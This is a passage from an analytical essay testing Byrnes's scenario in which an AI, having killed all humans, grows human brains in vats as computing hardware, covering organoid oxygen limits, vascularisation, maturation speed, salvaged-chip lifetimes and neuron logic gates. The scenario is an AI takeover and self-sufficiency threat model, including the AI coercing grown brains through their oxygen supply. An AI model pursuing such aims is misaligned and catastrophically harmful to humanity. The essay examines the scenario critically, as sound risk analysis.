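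Organoids stop growing mainly because they have no blood supply. Oxygen and food have to soak in from the surface, and the cells near the surface use most of the oxygen before it gets far. Physiologists can calculate how far. In a ball of tissue, oxygen reaches the centre only if the radius is no greater than

R = √(6DC / Q)

where D is how fast oxygen diffuses through the tissue, C is its concentration at the surface, and Q is how much the tissue uses per unit of volume each second. A 1.5-kilogram brain running on 20 watts uses about 0.028 moles of oxygen per cubic metre per second. With typical values for the others (2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for D, and 0.2 moles per cubic metre for C, about what warm liquid takes up from air), R is about 0.3 millimetres. The largest ball that could live in this way would be about 0.6 millimetres across.

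This agrees well with laboratory results. *Emerging Regenerative Medicine for Spinal Cord Injury* reports that organoids without working vessels are at particular risk of oxygen shortage in the core once they are wider than 0.4 to 0.6 millimetres. Organoids can grow larger than that because young tissue uses less oxygen than an adult brain, and because the outer shell survives when the middle dies. Supplying pure oxygen instead of air would raise C about fivefold, but the radius depends on the square root of C, so the radius would only slightly more than double. A human brain has the volume of more than ten million balls 0.6 millimetres wide. Flattening the tissue wouldn't solve the problem either, since the human cortex is 2 to 5 millimetres thick.

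A grown brain would need blood vessels, or something that does their job, throughout its volume. In a natural brain the finest vessels are about 0.04 millimetres apart. Cakir and colleagues altered stem cells so that some formed vessel-like networks inside an organoid, which reduced the oxygen shortage and kept more cells alive. Salmon and colleagues built a chip on which vessels grew into an organoid from outside, but *Human in vitro models of neurovasculature* reports that the vessels penetrated only about 0.04 millimetres. *Cerebral Organoids with Integrated Endothelial Networks Emulate the Neurovascular Unit* (Fumadó Navarro, Crilly and colleagues, 2025) describes organoids with built-in networks of vessel cells and less cell death in the core.

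These vessels also improve the tissue itself. Organoids without them resemble immature fetal brain, with fewer cell types and irregular electrical activity, according to *The role of endothelial-derived factors in neural tube development*. *Vascularised Brain Organoids* reports that vessel cells need the drag of moving fluid to mature properly. But the networks still form in random patterns, and nobody has yet connected them reliably to an outside pump, according to *Emerging Regenerative Medicine for Spinal Cord Injury*. Without that connection, vessels can make an organoid healthier but not much larger.

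Joining organoids is another way to get more brain tissue. In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University linked four of them, representing sensory neurons, spinal cord, thalamus (the relay between the senses and the cortex) and cortex, into a chain of nearly four million cells. When the researchers applied capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, to the sensory end, activity spread along the chain. That year Annie Kathuria's group at Johns Hopkins University combined several brain regions with early blood-vessel tissue and obtained six to seven million neurons, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

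Human brain tissue grows much better when an animal supplies the blood. In 2022 Omer Revah and colleagues, also working with Pașca, transplanted human cortical organoids into the brains of newborn rats whose immune systems could not reject them. Rat blood vessels grew into the tissue. Over three months the transplants grew ninefold in volume and filled about a third of one hemisphere. Their neurons became about six times larger than matching neurons in a dish. Some of the human cells responded when the researchers moved the rat's whiskers. The team also made human neurons sensitive to light and gave the rats water when a blue light activated those neurons. After 15 days of training, the rats licked for water when the light came on.

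The same cells grew far better in the rat than in the dish, so the lack of a body is much of what limits organoids. The rat's blood, and signals from the rest of its brain, supplied what the dish lacked. This supports Byrnes's argument in one respect, because it suggests that nobody would have to redesign the neurons. But the experiment doesn't show how to provide what the rat's body supplied without using a rat.

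### Keeping a whole brain alive

Surgeons can avoid having to grow blood vessels by starting with a brain that already has them. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues at Yale University obtained 32 pig heads from a slaughterhouse. Four hours after the animals died, they began pumping a blood substitute through the brains' arteries, and they continued for six hours at body temperature. The small vessels reopened, the tissue used oxygen and glucose again, and neurons in slices taken afterwards could still fire. Comparable untreated brains decayed.

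The researchers found none of the organised, brain-wide activity seen in awake or sleeping animals. They had added drugs to the fluid that suppress neural activity, partly to protect the cells, so the experiment could not show whether a brain in this condition could work. It did show that a machine can supply a large mammal's brain for several hours, but a grown brain would need to be supplied for years.

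The blood substitute contained haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and a grown brain would probably need something similar. An adult human brain uses about 2.5 millimoles of oxygen a minute. A litre of ordinary culture liquid in contact with air holds about 0.2 millimoles, so a pump would have to push at least 13 litres a minute through the brain, compared with about three-quarters of a litre of real blood. Using pure oxygen instead of air would reduce the required flow to two or three litres a minute, still several times the normal flow.

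### Plants and oxygen

Byrnes's raw materials, plants and oxygen, are almost enough for a person. Plants supply energy and the building blocks of protein, though a diet of plants alone lacks vitamin B12, which microbes make. But a person also has a gut to break down food, a liver to process it and glands to produce hormones.

A vat has none of these organs, so the culture medium (the liquid that feeds the cells) has to contain the finished products. A typical medium for neurons includes glucose, amino acids, vitamins and salts, plus insulin and a protein that carries iron. In Hill's protocol, the medium also contains growth factors, which are proteins that help neurons survive and mature. The cells are kept at 37 °C in air with 5 per cent carbon dioxide, which keeps the acidity right. Manufacturers make the proteins in engineered microbes or animal cells and then purify them.

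An AI that could engineer cells could presumably make these ingredients from sugar, and the sugar from plants. Byrnes is right about the elements and probably right about the raw materials, but he leaves out the processing in between, which amounts to a small pharmaceutical industry. The whole process must also stay sterile, because some bacteria can double in half an hour in a warm liquid full of sugar, while fast-growing animal cells take about a day and neurons don't divide.

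Companies that want to grow meat from animal cells have the strongest incentive to make this processing cheap. David Humbird, a chemical engineer, estimated in 2021 that a large plant could produce animal cells for about $37 a kilogram, even on optimistic assumptions about the cost of ingredients. He thought this too expensive to replace ordinary meat. In 2024 Laura Pasitka and colleagues reported growing chicken cells at very high density in a medium that cost $0.63 a litre, and projected a cost of nearly $14 a kilogram ($6.20 a pound) for a plant not yet built.

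At either price, the cells for a 1.5-kilogram brain would cost less than $60. But Pasitka's chicken cells float in a tank, divide quickly and are harvested within weeks. Neurons have to form an organised tissue and stay alive for years, so the running cost matters more than the cost of the cells. An adult brain uses about 100 grams of glucose a day. A rich standard medium contains 4.5 grams a litre, so the brain would use up the glucose in about 22 litres a day. At $0.63 a litre, that would cost $14 a day, or about $5,000 a year. A laboratory medium for neurons contains growth factors and can cost hundreds of dollars a litry. At $200 a litre, the yearly cost would be $1.6 million.

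A well-designed system would cost much less than the higher figure, because it could clean the liquid and add fresh glucose instead of throwing it away, as the kidneys and gut do for blood. The growth factors would still need replacing, since they break down in warm liquid within hours or days. The cost of raw materials therefore seems unlikely to rule out grown brains. The cost of the blood supply is not yet known, because nobody has built one that works throughout a piece of brain tissue grown outside an animal.

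## How long a brain takes to grow and to train

Even with a working blood supply, a grown brain would be of little use at first. A newborn has nearly all the cortical neurons it will ever have but cannot hold up its own head. A capable brain also needs years for its neurons to branch, connect and learn.

### The human timetable

Pregnancy takes about nine months. Most children say their first words at around one and speak in sentences by three, though their brains go on pruning synapses into their twenties. School typically ends at about 18, and difficult jobs take longer to learn. Surgeons, for example, often finish training after 30.

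The brain needs the most energy early in this period. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used existing brain scans to calculate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At its peak in childhood, the brain's glucose use equals 66 per cent of the energy the whole body uses at rest, and 43 per cent of the body's daily energy needs. According to PsyPost's account of the study, the 66 per cent applies at age four, and the brain's glucose use is highest at five. A four-year-old typically uses about 45 watts at rest, so the brain's share would be about 30 watts, about one and a half times an adult's.

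Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains use the most glucose. They argue this supports the idea that human childhood is long partly because the brain leaves little energy for the rest of the body. A brain in a vat would have no body competing with it for food. Fifteen years at 30 watts comes to about 3,900 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity a typical British home uses in eighteen months. Life support would add to this, but energy would not be the main difficulty.

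### Why human neurons mature slowly

Brain tissue grown in a nutrient-rich liquid appears to mature no faster than a child's brain, which suggests that a shortage of food doesn't limit how fast the brain matures. The best test so far is an experiment by Paola Arlotta's group at Harvard University, described in NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026). The group kept organoids of human cortex, each about the size of a peppercorn and containing more than a million cells, alive for nearly six years. The researchers estimated the cells' age from chemical marks on their DNA, which change predictably as human tissue ages, and the estimates matched the time the cells had spent in the laboratory. Many milestones, including some that normally come after birth, appeared when they would have in a child.

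The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that the neurons in these organoids began to lose their signals after about a year. For a second batch, the group switched to a liquid with less glucose and with salt levels closer to those in the body. After a year these organoids had more neurons, more mature synapses and stronger electrical activity than organoids in the usual liquid, and they were still active after two years. The extra glucose in the usual liquid had not made the first batch develop faster.

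Neurons also mature largely at their own species' pace when transplanted into another animal. Human cortical neurons transplanted into a mouse take nine months to develop adult-like shapes and connections, while mouse neurons in the same place take four weeks. In a similar experiment on rats with a version of Parkinson's disease, cited in *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* (Hergenreder, Minotti and colleagues, 2024), transplanted mouse neurons restored the rats' lost abilities after four weeks, pig neurons after three months and human neurons after five months. *Human cortical neurons rapidly generated by embryonic stem cell programming* describes another set of transplants, in which human cells matured gradually. Two months after the operation, 80 per cent of them still carried a marker of immature neurons. By six months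 only 3 per cent did, but no more than 41 per cent carried a marker of mature ones.

The surroundings do make some difference. Revah's organoids did better in rats than in a dish, and the review *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology* reports the same of other transplants. The most likely explanation is that the dish holds the neurons back and a living brain removes that limit. These experiments don't show that a host can make human neurons develop faster than normal.

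Part of the delay comes from chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around. These marks affect which genes a cell can read. *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* (Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues, 2024) reports that in human progenitors, the cells that become neurons, many of the genes a mature neuron needs carry two marks at once, one that favours reading the gene and one that blocks it. An enzyme called EZH2 adds the blocking mark. Neurons lose the block gradually, so the genes become active over months. The barrier is called epigenetic because it changes how cells use their genes without changing the genes themselves. Young mouse neurons contain less of the RNA from which cells make EZH2, which fits their faster development.

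Metabolism inside the neuron also affects how fast it matures. In *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development* (2023), Iwata, Casimir and colleagues found that mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, matured in three to four weeks in mouse neurons but took several months in human ones. The review *Old enough to be a model* (2026) adds that human cells break down their proteins more slowly than mouse cells, which helps explain why their early development takes two to three times as long. The gap later widens to about tenfold for neuron maturation, according to Ciceri and colleagues. The team does not know whether one clock controls all the changes or each has its own.

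### Attempts to speed them up

Ciceri and colleagues first switched off 21 genes, one at a time, in young human neurons. For 12 of the genes, this led to larger surges of calcium, a sign of electrical activity. The team then used a drug to block EZH2 much earlier, in the progenitors, from day 12 to day 20 of the culture. They washed the drug out before the neurons formed, so any effect had to come from a lasting change in the cells.

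By day 35, the genes linked to maturity were about as active in neurons from treated progenitors as in untreated neurons at day 50. The neurons formed between days 20 and 25, so they took about two weeks to reach a stage that normally takes about four. At day 30 they were no more excitable than untreated neurons, but by day 50 they fired more spikes in response to the same current, and at day 65 they had more synapses.

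The treatment also had side effects. It activated some genes that were inactive in untreated neurons at either age. In organoids, it slightly increased the share of neurons that normally form early, reduced the share that form late, and made astrocytes, a type of supporting cell, appear too soon. A drug that speeds up neuron development but changes the mix of cells could disrupt the layers of a whole cortex.

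Hergenreder and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested 2,688 compounds and combined four of the most promising. Two of the drugs act on the marks around DNA, and two imitate the effects of neural activity. A week after the drugs were removed, more than 90 per cent of treated neurons fired when stimulated, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of untreated ones, although the team recorded from only 11 neurons in each group. Treated neurons also had more synapses. But their resting voltage was still far from the adult range, and they had not switched to the adult version of an important receptor. Untreated human neurons were less mature after 50 days than rat neurons were after 14.

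Iwata and colleagues increased the activity of mitochondria in human neurons, and the cells developed complex shapes, stronger electrical responses and working synapses weeks early. Slowing the mitochondria in mouse neurons delayed their development, which is good evidence that metabolism helps to set the pace. Another method produces neurons sooner by switching on selected genes in stem cells, which skips the progenitor stage. *Temporal Transcriptional Regulation of Human Neuronal Differentiation via Forward Programming* found that these neurons then mature at the usual speed. Adding one more gene, NEUROD2, raised a single marker of maturity.

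These experiments saved weeks in a process that takes years, and none produced an adult neuron. Nobody has tried to keep up the faster pace through the equivalent of childhood. Doing so might also defeat the purpose. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that when biologists transplanted human and chimpanzee neurons, the human neurons grew branches more slowly at first but ended up with more complex branches. Arlotta asked The Transmitter's reporter about acceleration: "Would you get the same brain or a different brain with different features?" Hergenreder and colleagues raise the same worry about their own cocktail.

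### Copying a model and raising a brain

Faster maturation would only partly answer Cannell's objection about training time, because a mature brain that has learned nothing is no more useful than an immature one. He adds that the main advantage of AI on silicon is its speed of thought.

AI developers spend months training a large model on thousands of chips, but they only have to do it once. Training produces a list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the list and suitable chips has everything the model learned. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. A developer who improves the model can send the new weights to every chip the same day.

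No instrument can read the synapses of one living brain and reproduce them in another, so each grown brain would have to learn to see and move, or to control a robot, before it learned a language and a trade. If that took 15 years, a million brains would need 15 million years of training in total, and most of what each had learned would be lost when it died. A better way of raising them would take 15 years to reach the workforce, and only the newest brains would benefit.

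Byrnes concedes that brains needing ten years of training might not matter in the situations Cannell has in mind. But an AI that has outlived humanity needs only some way to survive in the long run, even a slow one.

### Waiting on salvaged hardware

At the start of Byrnes's example, every human is dead, and one AI as able as von Neumann controls two robots from a chip connected to a solar panel. With each chip and solar panel the robots salvage, the AI can run another copy of itself, and the copies can build and repair more robots from scrap. The AIs would rely on scrap until they could grow brains or make chips.

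A critic replied that power and maintenance would fail first, because without staff, electricity grids would collapse within days and generators would break within weeks or months. The critic also thought AIs in this position would be unable to keep producing robots for at least 300 to 3,000 years. Byrnes pointed out that his panels were not connected to the grid, and the critic agreed that the AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. This settles the argument about the grid, but the panels and chips would still have to last.

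Field data on solar panels support Byrnes. *Photovoltaic Degradation Rates* (Jordan and Kurtz, 2013) reports that panels lose a median of 0.5 per cent of their output a year, with a mean of 0.8 per cent, based on nearly 2,000 measurements. At the median rate, a panel still produces 86 per cent of its original power after 30 years. Inverters, which turn a panel's current into mains electricity, usually last only 10 to 15 years, and car batteries three to five. An AI could avoid some of these replacements by connecting its chips to the panels through simpler electronics and shutting down at night.

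How long chips last is harder to judge, because few operators keep AI chips running for more than several years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of use on a machine with 18,688 GPUs. Its operators had to carry out three rounds of repairs, two to the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one to their circuit boards. The study found that a GPU's reliability depended strongly on how well the machine removed its heat, which supports Byrnes's plan to keep the chips cool.

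Newer chips under heavy load fail fairly often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on 16,384 GPUs, during which faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the work 220 times, or about 9 faults a year for every 100 GPUs. Some of these chips probably worked again after a restart, so 9 per cent is a pessimistic figure for permanent failures at that age. An AI that lost 9 per cent of its working chips every year would have about a quarter left after 15 years and about 0.6 per cent after 55. If it started with 100 million chips, over half a million would still work after 55 years. Old chips may fail faster than new ones, but an AI could store most of its chips unpowered, which would spare them much of the wear from heat.

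Salvaged hardware therefore looks able to last a few decades, as Byrnes says, though there are no data on how 40-year-old GPUs perform. If rebuilding took the critic's 300 years, the chips would almost certainly have failed by then. The AI would also need time to learn how to grow brains. A fault in the growth procedure might appear only when a brain reached the equivalent of adolescence, and every correction would take another decade or more to test. Forty years would allow only two or three full consecutive attempts, although the AI could run many variations at the same time.

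### A million grown brains

A simple calculation shows how large the operation would be. As an illustration, suppose that an AI wants one million grown brains in service, that each needs 15 years of growth and training, and that each then works for 40 years. To replace those that stop working, the AI must start

1,000,000 ÷ 40 = 25,000 brains a year,

or about 70 a day. Because each spends 15 years in preparation, the number in training at any moment is

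25,000 × 15 = 375,000.

The AI would therefore have to keep 1.375 million brains alive to have a million at work. At 30 watts each, the 375,000 brains in training would use about 11 megawatts, not counting life support.

These figures describe a system that is already running. If the AI started from nothing and began growing 25,000 brains a year, the first would be ready in year 15, and it would not have a million until year 55. If it instead started 100,000 a year for ten years, it would have a million after about 25 years, but it would have to raise a million brains at once, and they would all wear out within the same decade. AIs on salvaged chips would have to do all the teaching until the first group finished.

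| Growth and training | Working life | Started each year | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 40 years | 25,000 | 375,000 |
| 20 years | 40 years | 25,000 | 500,000 |
| 7.5 years | 40 years | 25,000 | 187,500 |
| 15 years | 10 years | 100,000 | 1,500,000 |

The 40-year working life is the most doubtful assumption. Human brains last that long in bodies, but Arlotta's organoids lived for nearly six years, and cultures in present devices last only months. If a brain worked for ten years, more brains would be in training than in use, and if the tissue died before it was 15, no brain would live long enough to start work.

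An AI could try to shorten the 15 years by making the neurons mature faster. If it could sustain the doubled pace that Ciceri and colleagues saw for a few weeks, and learning sped up to match, the number in training would fall by half. The evidence for faster maturation covers only the earliest stage of a neuron's life, and there is no evidence that learning would speed up too.

Starting from older progenitors would save much less time. Arlotta's group mixed progenitors from nine-month-old organoids with progenitors from 15-day-old ones. Within two weeks the older cells made types of neuron that normally appear at about two months, skipping the earlier types. An AI could perhaps start new brains from a stock of such cells, but this would save only about six weeks, and the brains might lack the early neurons that a cortex needs.

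More hours of teaching each day might shorten a brain's training by years. A child spends roughly 1,000 hours a year in lessons, or 13,000 over 13 years of school. A brain that was awake for 16 hours a day, with no holidays, could fit those hours into a little over two years. But children also learn a lot outside lessons, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people remember more when they spread out their practice. There is also no reason to think that a two-year-old brain could follow lessons meant for a teenager, however many hours of teaching it had received.

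Byrnes hopes that brains too big for a skull would be smarter, and smarter brains might learn faster. But among people, brain size correlates only weakly with intelligence test scores, and mammals with larger brains generally take longer to mature.

The evidence best supports giving the brains simpler work. Children have done useful jobs throughout history, and after 1833 British law still allowed most textile mills to employ nine-year-olds. A brain that only had to steer a robot through routine tasks might be ready in ten years or less, and it could keep learning while it worked. An AI that needed brains to work as engineers and scientists would have to wait much longer.

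## Whether brain tissue could run arbitrary programs

An AI could avoid most of this teaching if it could copy itself onto a grown brain, as people copy a program onto a new laptop, but nobody knows how to do that.

### Programs and skills

A programmable computer keeps its instructions in memory, separate from the circuits that carry them out, so the same circuits can do a different job when the instructions change. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that could do the work of any other computing machine if given a description of that machine as input. Modern computers use the same principle, which is why a laptop can do accounts and play chess with no change to its wiring.

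A brain stores skills in its wiring. Learning to ride a bicycle changes a child's synapses, and nobody can copy that skill into another child, who has to practice too.

People can follow written instructions. Someone with a pencil, plenty of paper and unlimited patience could carry out any computer program one step at a time and get the same answer as the computer. So a brain can run arbitrary programs in principle, but slowly. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) imagined a questioner asking an unseen respondent to add 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent takes about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

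### An AI's arithmetic by hand

A large language model writes text one word, or part of a word, at a time, and chooses each one by multiplying numbers that represent the text so far by its weights. A model that used a trillion weights once each would do about 10¹² multiplications per word. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleeping or making mistakes, would need 10¹³ seconds, or about 320,000 years, to produce one word. A smaller model would not help much. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes guesses that one pass forwards and backwards through GPT-3, a model from 2020, takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which would take 95,000 years at the same pace.

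Yet even at Carlsmith's low estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain has enough computing power to do the trillion multiplications for each word in a tenth of a second. The person with the pencil works at one 100-trillionth of that speed. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, each word would still take 21 minutes. Nvidia's B200 chip, at its rated speed, would take about 0.2 milliseconds.

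The brain's low power use doesn't help either. Over 320,000 years, a 20-watt brain would use about 200 trillion joules (56 million kilowatt-hours) to produce the word, while the chip would use about 0.2 joules.

The same person can say two or three words a second in conversation. Byrnes roughly estimates that GPT-3 needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per thought as the part of the cortex that handles language and concepts. By that estimate, the brain is within a factor of ten of GPT-3 when it uses its own method, and falls far behind only when it has to follow GPT-3's.

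Byrnes gives the example of a laptop simulating a pocket calculator. If the calculator has 5,000 transistors and takes 1,000 clock ticks to multiply two numbers, a laptop that simulates every transistor has to make five million updates to get a product it could have computed directly in a few ticks. Nearly all of the laptop's work goes into keeping track of transistors. Byrnes also mentions DICE, a program that simulates early video games in this way. In 2011 the fastest computers available could not run its version of Pong, a game from 1972, at normal speed.

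A person multiplying on paper wastes capacity in a similar way. They use billions of neurons to recognise digits, steer the pencil and remember what to carry, and produce one product every ten seconds. Byrnes uses his example to argue against simulating brains on chips, but the same reasoning counts against using a brain to imitate a chip. He says that one substrate (the physical material that does the computing) may suit a particular algorithm much better than another. He regards the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, as mostly a workaround for slow signalling by neurons.

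### Logic gates made of neurons

An engineer might hope to do better by using neurons directly as logic gates, the elementary circuits of a computer. One kind, the NAND gate, outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and enough of them, correctly connected, can form any digital circuit.

Laboratories have made simple logic devices from living neurons. The Weizmann Institute's *Logic devices from neuronal cultures* describes diodes, which pass signals in only one direction, and an oscillator, in which a burst of activity travels repeatedly around a loop. Bull and Uroukov, in *Towards neuronal computing*, report making NOT and OR functions in three-dimensional cell cultures. They conclude that such cultures could in principle compute anything a computer can, since those two functions are enough to make any digital circuit.

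*Engineered biological neuronal networks as basic logic operators* (2025), from ETH Zurich, gives a better idea of how far such gates are from a computer. The team grew rat neurons in silicone channels on top of an electrode array, a chip whose many small contacts stimulate neurons and record their spikes. Two groups of input neurons led to one output group. Tunnels 250 nanometres wide blocked the input axons but let tiny outgrowths of the output neurons reach in and form synapses, so signals travelled one way. The team stimulated both inputs and measured how soon the output neurons fired. When the inputs differed in voltage, the output behaved roughly like an AND or OR gate, and when they differed in frequency, it behaved like a NAND or NOR gate.

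These gates were slow and unreliable. The team waited up to 10 milliseconds for each response, while a chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. The team excluded networks that conveyed less than one bit per use, and the rest conveyed at most about 1.5 bits, so it was hard to distinguish more than two states. Signals sometimes failed to cross a synapse. The groups of neurons ranged from a single cell to tens of cells, so no two gates were quite alike. The team had not yet built larger circuits from the gates, which it says would require controlling the number, strength and direction of the synapses.

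Use can also change which logical operation a gate performs. Repeatedly stimulated neurons respond a little later each time, and *An experimental evidence-based computational paradigm for new logic-gates in neuronal activity* (2013) found that these delays added up to about 6 milliseconds in a chain of five neurons. A gate's output depends on whether its signals arrive together, so some gates switched operations as the delays grew.

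A brain would run the language model too slowly even if each of its 86 billion neurons were a NAND gate that never failed and could be wired to any design. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes about 600 NAND gates, so the brain would contain some 140 million multipliers. If every neuron worked 100 times a second, producing one word of text would take about 70 seconds. But neurons cannot all fire that fast. At the 0.16 spikes a second that Lennie thought the cortex's energy supply could sustain, each word would take 12 hours, even with no neurons set aside to store the weights.

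Real gates would also sometimes fail. If each gate failed once in a thousand uses, nearly half of the multiplications would involve an error. In 1956 John von Neumann showed that engineers can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by adding extra ones, but the extra parts would make the brain even slower. Language models tolerate some imprecision, since developers often round their weights to eight bits or fewer, so noise would matter less here than in bank accounting.

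### Why nobody can load the weights

Using synapses as the AI's weights would be much more efficient, since a synapse already does something like a multiplication each time a spike arrives. The brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would also be more than enough for a trillion weights, but somebody would have to set their strengths.

A computer stores each number at an address, so a program can read or replace whatever is at location 4,017. Synapses have no addresses, and each memory depends on many synapses while each synapse contributes to many memories, so an engineer has no list of separate items to overwrite. The brain finds a memory through a cue. In an example from Byrnes, Alice shows Bob a painting and asks whether it reminds him of anything. He can't think of anything until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him at school, and then he sees the likeness at once.

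Present instruments cannot access the synapses either. Electrode arrays record spikes, not the strength of synapses, and they reach few cells. The ETH Zurich array has 26,400 electrodes but can record from only 1,020 at a time and send 32 independent signals. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unconventional computing materials, describes the inside of a living cell as largely opaque. It adds that no two organoids have the same connections, so even a perfect record of one organoid's synapses would not describe another's. It characterizes living tissue as having "maximal adaptivity and minimal programmability".

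Biologists can map synapses in dead tissue by slicing it very thinly and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A human brain has about two million times as many synapses, and the images give only indirect evidence of how strong each one is. Programming a brain would require more than a map, because trillions of specific synapses would have to be set to chosen strengths in living tissue, and no technique comes close to doing that.

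The AI also could not load the weights through the senses. Byrnes thinks 100 bits a second for 25 years is, if anything, an overestimate of what a person permanently remembers. At that rate, memorising a terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years.

An engineer might instead try to make the neurons produce whatever activity a program needed, without changing the synapses. An experiment with monkeys suggests that this would be difficult. *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2024) describes how researchers linked the monkeys' motor cortex, which controls movement, to a computer and challenged the animals to change the natural order of its activity, for instance by running a sequence backwards. They could not do it, even with visual feedback and the offer of a reward, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account, Pecchia's *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*.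 Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, compares the limit to a tennis player whose serve stops improving after hours of practice. The experiment lasted only an hour or two, and months of training might well change the sequences, but a computer can switch to an entirely different program in seconds.

The brain may be hard to copy for the same reason it is efficient. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) argues that hardware becomes much more efficient only if it computes with its own physics instead of imitating exact digital steps. But every such device comes out slightly different, and a network that learns on one adapts to those differences. What the network learns then works only on that device and is lost when the device fails, which is why the review calls such computation "mortal". Chips avoid this because manufacturers use energy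 and effort to make them behave identically. If the review is right, we shouldn't expect hardware that grows itself and uses 20 watts to also accept a copy of any file.

### A new mind instead of a copy

So no method known today could move an AI made of weights onto a grown brain. The AI could only teach the brain, much as AI developers train a small model to imitate a large one's answers. The brain might learn the AI's knowledge and manners, but it would be a different mind.

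That mind might have aims of its own. This is an inference, since no experiment tests it directly, but human families offer some support. Parents have great influence over their children and still cannot decide what they will want as adults. A brain grown from human cells would probably have something like human drives, including fear, curiosity and a wish for company. The AI would then face the same problem that AI-safety researchers worry about with AI, which is how to make a capable mind want what its maker wants.

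In Byrnes's scenario, the AI has already killed everyone. If it then grew a million human brains and gave them robots, it would be bringing back the kind of mind it had eliminated. The AI would have strong control over the brains, because it would control their oxygen and could discard any that behaved badly. But that control would weaken as its own chips failed and the brains did more of the work. The brains also would not make the AI self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, because they would not be copies of it.

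### Grown workers with robot bodies

Byrnes could accept all of this, because his argument requires only useful workers, not copies. To control a robot, a brain only needs to be able to learn.

Learning to use a robot takes far less access to the brain than copying a mind would. Many deaf people can follow speech through a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve with about 22 electrodes, because their brains learn to interpret the crude signal. Paralysed people have moved robot arms with implants of about 100 electrodes. The robot could also be far away, because a radio signal travels 1,000 kilometres in about 3 milliseconds, while people take about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see. Detailed vision would be harder, because about a million nerve fibres leave each eye and no implant provides nearly that many separate signals.

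Cannell and Byrnes agree that the cortex, the cerebellum, the thalamus and the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions) together form a general-purpose learning system. People learn surgery and software engineering with a brain that evolved before either existed, which is good evidence for this. Cannell thinks the system does essentially the same computations as today's artificial neural networks, but Byrnes disagrees. If Byrnes is right, an AI's weights would be the wrong values for the synapses, even if somebody could set them.

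A general learner is less efficient at any one job than a program written for that job. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, has said a system designed to play chess can beat people even if its brain is much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes found this plausible after a rough check. He thinks a chess program of superhuman strength needs fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. An AI running on chips can use one small program for chess and another for steering a robot, but an AI running only on brains would need a whole brain for each.

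Byrnes expects his brains to make up for some of this by being bigger and therefore smarter. He also expects his near-freezing coolant to work better than blood, which is only slightly cooler than the brain. Ordinary blood flow removes the heat of a 20-watt brain while warming by less than half a degree, so a much colder liquid could carry away more. But the coolant could not run through the tissue itself, since surgeons cool a patient's brain below 20 °C to stop its activity. It would have to chill the blood substitute outside the brain, and any flow of that substitute large enough to supply the oxygen would already remove most of the heat.

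Slow signals are a more serious problem for bigger brains. A brain twice as wide has eight times the volume, and signals take twice as long to cross it unless its axons are thicker. Species with bigger brains aren't always smarter. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, but its cortex has only about a third as many neurons. Byrnes could reply that he would add human cortex, but no experiment has tested whether that would work.

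None of this affects Claim 1, since a brain can compute without running other people's software, or Claim 2, which still depends mainly on a blood supply. Claim 3 fails if it means running an existing AI on brain tissue, at least by any method now known. If it means doing skilled work, it remains plausible, because people do such work with the same kind of organ. But the second reading makes Claim 4 harder to meet, because every worker has to spend years learning.

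Grown workers might help the AI most by making chips, because a million trained brains with robots could supply much of the labour that fabs need. The AI could then keep running unchanged on new chips, but it would still need fabs or the simpler electron-beam method that Byrnes proposes.

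## What computers made of living neurons have done so far

Laboratories have been giving small cultures of neurons simple tasks for more than 20 years, but nobody has grown a brain to do a computer's work. A living-neuron computer is a device in which electronics stimulate cultured neurons and read their spikes to perform a task. The best known is the CL1, which the Australian company Cortical Labs launched in 2025. These devices give the most direct evidence on whether someone could grow computing hardware on purpose (Claim 2) and whether it could do the work of chips (Claim 3).

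### How the devices work

Technicians make stem cells from a small sample of blood or skin and turn them into neurons. This gives an indefinite supply, as Brett Kagan, then Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, explains in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. The neurons grow on an electrode array in a nutrient liquid.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a study by Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, write the rest of the process as three functions, one inside another:

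output = d(b(e(input)))

The encoder, e, is software that turns the input into electrical pulses, for example by sending pulses more often for a brighter pixel. The function b is the cells' response. The decoder, d, is software that turns their spikes into an answer, for example by moving a paddle up when one group of electrodes records more spikes than another. The device then sends feedback pulses that depend on how good the answer was. These pulses can change the cells' synapses, and so change b. Zhou and colleagues keep the encoder and decoder fixed while a culture learns, so any improvement has to come from the cells. When the software also changes, it is much harder to tell what the cells learned.

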